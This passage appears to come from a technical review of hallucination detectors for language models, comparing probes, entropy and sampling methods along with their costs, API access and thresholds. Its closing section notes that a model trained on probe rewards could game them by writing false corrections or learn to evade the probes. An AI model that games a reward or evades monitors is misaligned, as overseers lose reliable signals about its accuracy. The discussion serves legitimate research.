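To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 queries from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be right answers to the same question, so the Obama example is not part of the data. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered each query once, choosing the most probable token at each step.

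They then ran each query again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that the model could not use the name when it produced the answer. They compared the model's next-token probabilities before blocking, $P$, with those after it, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.28. If it changes them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.001, so the name hardly affects the answer.

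Cheang and colleagues counted an error as association-driven if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers. They counted all other errors as unconnected to the subject.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unconnected errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Unconnected errors were more than five times as common as association-driven errors for both models, but the ratio varied with how famous the person was. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% association-driven errors and 94% unconnected errors. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Association-driven errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see these errors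 more often than the totals suggest.

Association-driven errors also resembled correct answers inside the model. At layer 25 of LLaMA's 32 layers, the last token's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 both among correct answers and among association-driven errors. The average was about 0.5 among unconnected errors, probably because the wording of the query dominates when the model has little information about the person. The silhouette coefficient, which is 0 when two groups overlap heavily and 1 when they separate completely, was 0.40 for unconnected errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for association-driven errors and correct answers.

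### How detectors did on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the two kinds of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that kind. They tested each probe on 200 correct answers and 200 errors of the same kind. The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Detector | Trained on labels | Unconnected errors | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|
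| Probe on the last token's hidden state | yes | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | yes | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | yes | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | no | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | no | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | no | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every detector did much worse on association-driven errors, but the best probe's lead over the answer's probability grew from 0.07 on unconnected errors to 0.20 on association-driven ones. For Mistral, the same probe's lead grew from 0.03 to 0.17. So a trained head seems to have the largest advantage over token probabilities on the errors that are hardest to detect.

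Sampling also did better than token probability on association-driven errors. If the model had repeated every such error in all five samples, agreement between samples could not have scored above 0.5. Some of these errors therefore vary between samples, so not all of them are confident errors.

An AUROC of 0.69 is still too low for most practical uses. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of association-driven errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced these figures to 43% and 23%. The probe for unconnected errors caught 84% of them at the same threshold and wrongly flagged under 4% of correct answers.

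A good overall score can hide this weakness. If a share $q$ of errors is association-driven, a detector's AUROC on all errors is

$$A=q\,A_{\text{assoc}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{unconn}}$$

For LLaMA's answer probability, this gives 0.80 with $q=0.16$, the share in the whole dataset, and 0.75 with $q=0.29$, the share for the most famous people. Both values look respectable even though the score does no better than guessing on one kind of error. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

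Token probability does poorly partly because of how the errors were sorted. Blocking the name can cause a large shift only if the name strongly affected the probabilities, which usually means the model was concentrating its probability on a few answers. The sorting rule therefore tends to select confident errors, so confidence unsurprisingly fails to detect them.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes the attention results predictable. As independent support, they report that corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token also had large effects on both correct answers and association-driven errors. I don't find this very independent, because if blocking attention to a name changes the answer, corrupting the hidden states that attention reads will usually change it too. The probe results are more informative, because the probes could have learned any difference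 between these errors and correct answers but learned only a weak one.

### Building the association into the training data

Sorting errors afterwards doesn't show whether an association caused them. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) controlled the association directly by training models built like GPT-2 on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of 10,000 invented people. Each person had a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city.

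The parameter $\rho$ controlled how well a surname predicted a person's attribute. With probability $\rho$, the person received the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise the software drew one at random from all possible values. Surnames therefore don't help predict birth city at $\rho=0$, while at $\rho=0.9$ about nine in ten people with the same surname share a birth city. This imitates real patterns such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

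Wang and colleagues then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people they created by changing middle names. Any answer about a new person counted as fabricated. To detect fabrications, they tried perplexity, token entropy, entropy within a sliding window, a score calculated from attention, and linear probes on hidden states. All of these got worse as $\rho$ increased, and at $\rho = 0.9$ most could no longer flag fabrications with reasonable precision. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the profiles to the training of an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

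A link that doesn't involve names can also make perplexity a weaker signal. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tied the wording of a question to the person's profession. Perplexity's AUROC was close to 1 without this link and fell sharply as the link became stronger.

Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. As $\rho$ increased, the models refused fewer questions about people who did not exist. They also correctly answered fewer questions about people in the training data, mostly because they refused questions they should have answered. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

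The experiment shows that a strong association can make detectors fail, but it tests whether they can distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones, which is not quite the same as distinguishing true answers from false ones. If 90% of the people with a surname come from one city, that city is a good guess for a new person with that surname, and the answer counts as fabricated only because the person doesn't exist.

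The same issue affects their theoretical argument, which uses a simplified model called kernel regression. The data are points on a sphere with labels of $+1$ or $-1$. In one part of the sphere, 99% of the labels agree, and in another part they are random. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor that fits all its training data and also generalises well will give outputs close to $0.99-0.01=0.98$ in absolute value throughout the first part, including at points that were not in its training data. A detector that flags low confidence therefore can't distinguish new points from familiar ones there. It could easily do so if the predictor had only memorised its training data, but such a predictor would be useless on new points.

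But 99% of the confident predictions for new points in that region are correct. The theorem shows that a model can't both use a reliable pattern and remain unsure wherever the pattern applies. The model is confidently wrong on the exceptions, which are rarer when the pattern is more reliable. The theorem doesn't cover probes, which could use more than the predictor's final output.

### Tests on larger models

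Wang and colleagues also tested four larger models on SimpleQA. They used two of the models through interfaces that gave them limited access, so they could not apply the same detectors to all four.

| Model | Methods tried |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B | Perplexity, token entropy, window entropy, attention score, linear probes |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Confidence as rated by the model from 1 to 5, and agreement among ten answers |

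Nobody controls the associations in these models' training data, so Wang and colleagues estimated them from Wikipedia. They took the most common of ten answers and measured how often its entities appear in the same articles as those in the question:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of articles that mention the question's entities and $B$ is the set that mention the answer's. If there are 1,000 articles in $A$, 500 in $B$ and 100 in both, $J$ is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.

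When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer's overlap with "computer scientist" is 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right answer. The model may have chosen a society associated with her profession without using what it had learned about her.

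Wang and colleagues divided the answers into five groups by overlap. Self-rated confidence and agreement between answers both increased with overlap. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got steadily worse as overlap increased, and most of them, including the linear probes, were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

The evidence for GPT-5 is much weaker than for the two open models. Wang and colleagues did not test token probabilities or probes on it. Its confidence might also rise with overlap partly because right answers tend to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question. This objection doesn't apply to the AUROCs for the open models, which compare right and wrong answers within a group, but the groups could still differ in other ways, such as how famous the subjects are or what kind of answer is required.

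### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In these experiments, a model might be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by looking only at questions that the model could answer. *HACK*, a later paper by an overlapping group, extends the work to more prompts and compares ways of catching these errors.

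Both papers first ask the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They count the answer as known if all six attempts match the reference answer exactly. Mistral-7B passed this test on 65% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For most of the other questions, none of its six answers was correct.

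The next step is to ask the known questions again after a short introduction. One introduction comes from someone who needs help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* also uses more ordinary introductions, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?". A wrong answer after any of these counts as an error despite knowledge.

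The papers measure certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy over ten samples. To decide which answers are certain, they take equal numbers of right and wrong answers and choose the threshold that best separates them. Wrong answers on the certain side of the threshold are the confident errors.

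In *HACK*, these introductions led the models to answer roughly 4% to 14% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of introduction. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident. The table gives the percentages for the two versions of Mistral-7B.

| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruct, TriviaQA | Instruct, Natural Questions |
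|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token's probability | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

Combining these rates suggests that confident errors, measured by the first token's probability, would affect roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions the base model can answer and 4% of those from Natural Questions. Such errors are uncommon but not negligible, especially since the user has no warning. Simhi and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-27B was as certain in its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so, which means the larger model did not help.

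However, "certain" can overstate the model's confidence. The threshold for the base Mistral model on TriviaQA was a probability of about 0.5, and one of Simhi and colleagues' examples has a probability of only 0.31. The word fits the instruction-tuned Mistral model better, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct. Simhi and colleagues give six examples, and I think the answers in two of them are right. One model changed its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Another was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness" instead of "biodiversity", but "species richness" is the more accurate term.

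*HACK* reports a manual check of 40 supposed errors, of which only one was essentially correct. Even a low rate of mislabelling could matter, because a model is more likely to be certain of a right answer, so mislabelled answers may be concentrated among the confident errors. If eight of the 40 errors were confident, including the mislabelled one, an eighth of the confident errors would be correct answers. Both papers also applied further filters that removed between 10% and 45% of the errors, which should have reduced the problem.

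Mislabelling is unlikely to explain all the confident errors. Another of the six examples asks who wrote the song "The Climb". Llama could name one of its writers, Jessi Alexander, but when the question followed the introduction about a school project, it answered Miley Cyrus, who sang the song. This looks like an association-driven error, although nobody tested this by blocking attention.

The confident errors also recurred across introductions more often than by chance. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two introductions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors. Simhi and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors are not noise, though correct answers mislabeled as errors would also recur.

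### Do probes catch more than certainty scores?

*HACK* compares methods by the share of confident errors each one catches. Some methods measure certainty by how varied ten sampled answers are or how improbable they are on average. Another is a probe, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at layer 15. The paper also tests prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer.

Probes caught confident errors more often than the certainty methods did, and the prompts caught them least often. The probes detected confident errors almost as well as other errors, while the certainty methods did much worse on confident errors than on others.

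This comparison is unfair to the certainty methods because it tests them on errors that other certainty measures had already rated as certain. They were bound to do badly, and Simhi and colleagues say they expected this. The result for probes is more interesting because the selection didn't guarantee that they would work. It suggests that when a model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one, its hidden states often differ from those behind a correct answer, even if its probabilities don't reflect the difference.

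Two other experiments in *HACK* support this. In the first, a probe trained to find errors despite knowledge after one type of introduction worked nearly as well after another, with a difference of less than five percentage points. In the second, shifting the model's hidden states towards those typical of correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge on TriviaQA, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly.

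### Could a head learn to spot these errors?

One could reply to Cheang and colleagues that trained heads miss confident errors because their training data contain too few such errors. If so, collecting more examples should help.

*HACK* raised the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65%. The new probe missed fewer confident errors than any other method tested, but the reported improvement was only 1% to 5%. Some of that might come from the probe flagging answers more readily after training on more errors.

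Cheang and colleagues' results count more strongly against the reply. They trained some probes on association-driven errors and no other kind, yet with LLaMA these probes detected such errors with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Training on both kinds of error did not help either, since the AUROC on unconnected errors fell from about 0.9 to 0.8.

The researchers also trained LLaMA itself to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. After training on 1,000 unconnected errors, it refused 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on 1,000 association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

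These experiments don't rule out a better head. A thousand examples is not many for a head that has to find a subtle difference, and LLaMA-3-8B is a small model. The last-token probe also appears to use the hidden state from just before the answer, while Orgad and colleagues found that the signal peaks at the answer tokens. Once "Chicago" is in the text, the model may represent a conflict with other things it has learned about Obama. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the model to judge its own answer or test long answers, where Obeso and colleagues' probes did well.

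I suspect that whether such a head works depends mostly on whether the model has learned the right answer. If it has learned both that Obama comes from Honolulu and that his name goes with Chicago, its hidden states may contain evidence against the wrong answer, and a head can learn from labels to use it. Gekhman and colleagues' results on hidden knowledge make this plausible, and the errors in *HACK* are of this kind by design. But if a model has only learned a false association, there may be nothing inside it that distinguishes the false answer from a true one. With more labels, the head would then learn only which types of question the model tends to get wrong. Cheang and colleagues did not check how many of their association-driven errors were on questions the model could otherwise answer, so it isn't clear how far the two sets of results conflict.

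The distinction also affects which other checks might catch these errors. The errors a model makes despite knowing the answer vary a lot between models. When *HACK* compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so asking a second model should catch many of them. An association common in public text is more likely to mislead both models in the same way. For association-driven errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources.

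## Costs, access and reliability in use

Outside checks can catch errors that a model's own signals miss, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every statement. A detector can narrow down what needs checking if developers can run it cheaply on the model they use and enough of its flags are right.

### What each detector requires

The percentages in the table are increases in running time on Mistral 7B, which Shelmanov and colleagues measured on 800 texts containing 18,852 claims.

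| Detector | Reads | Labels for training | New fitting for each model | Extra generations | Added time | Works while text streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | Probabilities | None | No | None | 0% to 0.2% | Yes |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities | None | No | None | 8.6% | After each claim |
| Self-evaluation | Text, or the probability of "True" | None | No | One verdict | One more call | After each sentence |
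| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | Text | None | No | 4 to 20 | Several times the original answer, unless samples run in parallel | No |
| Weighted average of scores | Text or probabilities | 100 to 200 answers | Probably | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |
| Linear probe, with or without adapters | Hidden states | 2,000 to 10,000 answers | Yes | None | About 5% or less without adapters | Yes |
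| UHead | Attention weights and probabilities | 3,300 answers | Yes | None | 4.9% | After each claim |

UHead's roughly 10 million parameters take up 40 MB of graphics memory, while the inference model for claim-conditioned probability takes up 1,546 MB. The size of a head hardly affects its speed. SAPLMA's classifier needs only 4 MB but added 4.7% to the running time, and Lookback Lens needs less than 1 MB but added 5.5%, so most of the extra time probably goes into collecting the internal signals. Heads that use attention weights also need software that stores them, which some fast implementations of attention don't do.

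The figures for UHead and claim-conditioned probability exclude the time needed to split the text into claims. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small specialised model could do this with negligible overhead, but they used GPT-4o in their pipeline. A linear probe on named entities doesn't need this step.

Shelmanov and colleagues report that training a head for one model took about 150 GPU-hours, including the search for good settings. A new model may not need new labels, however. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

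Sampling is much slower than any of this. Li and colleagues timed detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the average time per dataset, which appears to exclude the time taken to generate the original answers.

| Detector | Seconds | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.9 | 3 |
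| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
| Length-normalised entropy, five samples | 435.3 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 443.8 | 224 |

Both entropy scores use the same five samples, so grouping answers by meaning accounts for only about 8 of the 444 seconds. Generating the samples takes nearly all the rest. The software generated roughly 50 tokens a second, so it probably wrote the samples one after another. A service that writes them in parallel would shorten the user's wait but still have to pay for the tokens.

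Self-evaluation could also be faster than it was here, because the model wrote 68 tokens on average and a verdict of "True" or "False" needs only one. Another sampling score, SAR, took 5.1 seconds with the same number of samples, presumably because that figure excludes the time spent generating them. The difference in time between reusing one answer and generating several more matters more than the exact figures.

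### Which services return token probabilities

Perplexity and token entropy take the least compute of any detectors, but users of the leading commercial models often can't calculate them because they can't get the token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't provide token probabilities.

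Turning reasoning off did not always make log-probabilities available in earlier models. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained them for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4, but the same kind of request failed with GPT-5.4-mini.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and then returned an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".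 The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format. In a September 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic listed the log-probability setting among those its service ignores. The service also returned only one answer per request, so ten samples required ten requests.

People outside these companies can therefore still run the detectors that need only text, such as SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy and comparison with another model's answer, but most of these are slower than the other detectors. OpenAI's rule also removes the temperature setting from requests that use reasoning, so developers can't adjust how varied the samples are.

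Access to token probabilities might not help much with reasoning models. Such a model may guess a date while reasoning and then copy it into the answer. The copied date would likely have a high probability because the model has already written it.

### Reading the text with a second, open model

A user can get around these limits by running an open model, such as Llama-3.3-70B, as a reader. The commercial service writes the answer, the user feeds the question and answer into the reader, and a probe scores each entity from the reader's hidden states. The reader can process a finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating the same text. It could also process the answer as it streams in.

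The main cost is hosting the separate model that reads the text. Obeso and colleagues note that this is more expensive than attaching a probe to the model that writes the text, because that model already computes the hidden states the probe uses.

The workaround of scoring an answer with a second model suits trained heads better than token probabilities. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained worked nearly as well on other models' answers, whereas token probabilities from a second model were barely better than chance on SelfCheckGPT's passages and the HalluEntity biographies. The user still has to obtain labels to train a probe, or use one that someone else has trained.

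It is less clear how well an open reader would check the strongest commercial models. Obeso and colleagues tested five open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, and even among these, the larger models' answers were harder to check. Answers from a much stronger model could be harder still, and its remaining errors may also be more plausible.

### What the accuracy means for a person checking flags

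Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 entities, of which 100 are fabricated. At a 10% false positive rate, any detector wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true entities. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues had a recall of 0.72 at this rate, so it would catch 72 of the fabrications. Perplexity had a recall of 0.30 and would catch 30.

A person checking the probe's 162 flags would find a fabrication 44% of the time, compared with 25% for perplexity's 120 flags. About 3% of unflagged entities would still be fabricated with the probe and 8% with perplexity, compared with 10% of all entities before any checking.

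Precision falls quickly when fabrications are rarer. If a share $\pi$ of entities is fabricated, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same two detectors, with $f$ fixed at 0.1.

| Fabricated, out of 1,000 | True entities flagged | Caught by probe | Probe's precision | Caught by perplexity | Perplexity's precision |
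|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 | 216 | 76% | 90 | 56% |
| 100 | 90 | 72 | 44% | 30 | 25% |
| 20 | 98 | 14 | 13% | 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 99 | 7 | 7% | 3 | 3% |

At 10 fabrications in 1,000, even the better detector gives about 14 false alarms for every fabrication it catches. This assumes recall stays the same, which may be optimistic. A model that fabricates less often has presumably stopped making many of its easy mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

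Long answers contain many entities, so these false alarms would be easy to notice. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B made about 64 checkable claims per answer. If all of them were true, a detector with a 10% false positive rate would still flag about six. A developer could raise the threshold to avoid this, but the detector would then catch fewer fabrications.

### Withholding flagged answers

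A system can refuse to answer instead of showing flags to the user. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with probes whose adapters they had trained to leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The software checked the probe's score for each token as the model wrote. If any score exceeded 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know".

For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Multiplying the two gives the percentages of all questions that each model answered correctly and wrongly:

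| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The probes removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers. They also removed about half of the correct ones for the two Llama models and Mistral, 61% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this loss makes the approach impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness, and that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

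For Llama-3.3-70B, the system gave up 11.6 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 45.4 wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is likely for a drug dose or a legal citation but perhaps not for a trivia question. But a model that answers fewer than one in five questions may be of little use even if its answers are better on average.

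SimpleQA is an unusually hard test for these models, which were wrong on most questions they attempted. Easier questions would leave fewer errors to remove and more correct answers to lose. The experiment also didn't compare against token entropy, which did well on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B and might have produced a similar tradeoff without extra computation.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector needs a threshold whenever its scores are used to make decisions. To get a false positive rate of 10%, a developer can score items known to be true and set the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. This method is the same for perplexity and a trained head, and both need labeled items. For a trained head, these items must be separate from the training data, because the head's scores will be more accurate on examples it was trained on than on new ones.

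A threshold set on 100 true items to give a 10% false positive rate could easily give about 5% to 17% on new ones. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Both ranges hold only if the new items resemble the old ones. A change of subject or task, or an update to the model, can shift the scores.

Estimating recall also requires known fabrications. If only 2% of entities are fabricated, a developer has to label about 5,000 entities to find 100 fabrications. If Claude labeled them automatically, with the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured for it on altered Wikipedia text, it would correctly label about 81 of the 100 fabrications. It would also label about 770 true entities as fabricated, so a threshold based on its labels would mostly reflect its mistakes.

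A developer can avoid labels by deciding how many items to flag, for example the most suspicious 5%, because that is all a reviewer has time to read. But without labels, the developer cannot know how many of those flags are right.

A trained head has one advantage in setting thresholds, because its output is meant to be a probability. If that probability is accurate, the developer can choose a threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of missing a fabrication and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging then pays off when the estimated probability of fabrication exceeds

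$$\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an answer is a 0.1 probability of error. An entropy of 0.9 can't be used this way until someone has measured how often answers with that entropy are wrong. The trained head's probabilities may also be wrong on new data, and rechecking them requires labels. Li and colleagues say of OpenHalDet that high-stakes use requires validation and calibration on the particular task, along with human review.

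A developer who collects labelled answers to set a threshold could also use some of them to combine several scores. Chauhan and colleagues' weighted averages of scores usually needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. The labels for a large trained head still cost much more.

### Detectors as training rewards

Detectors can also help train a model, and their low cost matters more there because training involves so many answers. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for retracting or correcting its fabrications. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same attempts with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much.

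A model trained on rewards from a detector may learn to pass the detector without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues blocked one way of doing this by calculating the rewards from the original model's hidden states, but the model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes accept.

After training the model, Prasad and colleagues checked whether the probes still worked. The fabrication probes had to read the trained model's hidden states and find the claims themselves. At a threshold of 0.7, they had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 with corrections inserted into the text, and 0.88 and 0.61 without. The probes therefore remained useful but missed 39% to 44% of fabrications. Prasad and colleagues don't give precision and recall at this threshold before training, so it is unclear whether training made the probes worse. Their validation AUROC of 0.94 comes from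 an easier test, in which Gemini had already marked the claims.

Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, with hidden states from either the original model or the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same, but the test covered only one training run.

Other results suggest the model did not simply become vague. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims after training, compared with 63.6 before. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. The trained model's scores on standard tests were mostly unchanged, though its accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

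The probes caught 56% of fabrications. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly, so the system directly resolved only about a third of all fabrications.

Much of the 58% overall reduction in fabrications came from using the detector while the model wrote, so that figure doesn't measure how much the rewards improved the model. The trained system reduced fabrications by 31% without inserted corrections. The original model, which had no reward training, achieved about the same reduction with the fabrication probes and inserted corrections. Inserting many corrections occasionally made the text break down, which a deployed system would have to prevent.

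Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also judged the final results, so the model could have learned to exploit errors that the probes had picked up from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which reduces this concern. They also acknowledge that training for longer than their 360 steps might teach the model to evade the probes.
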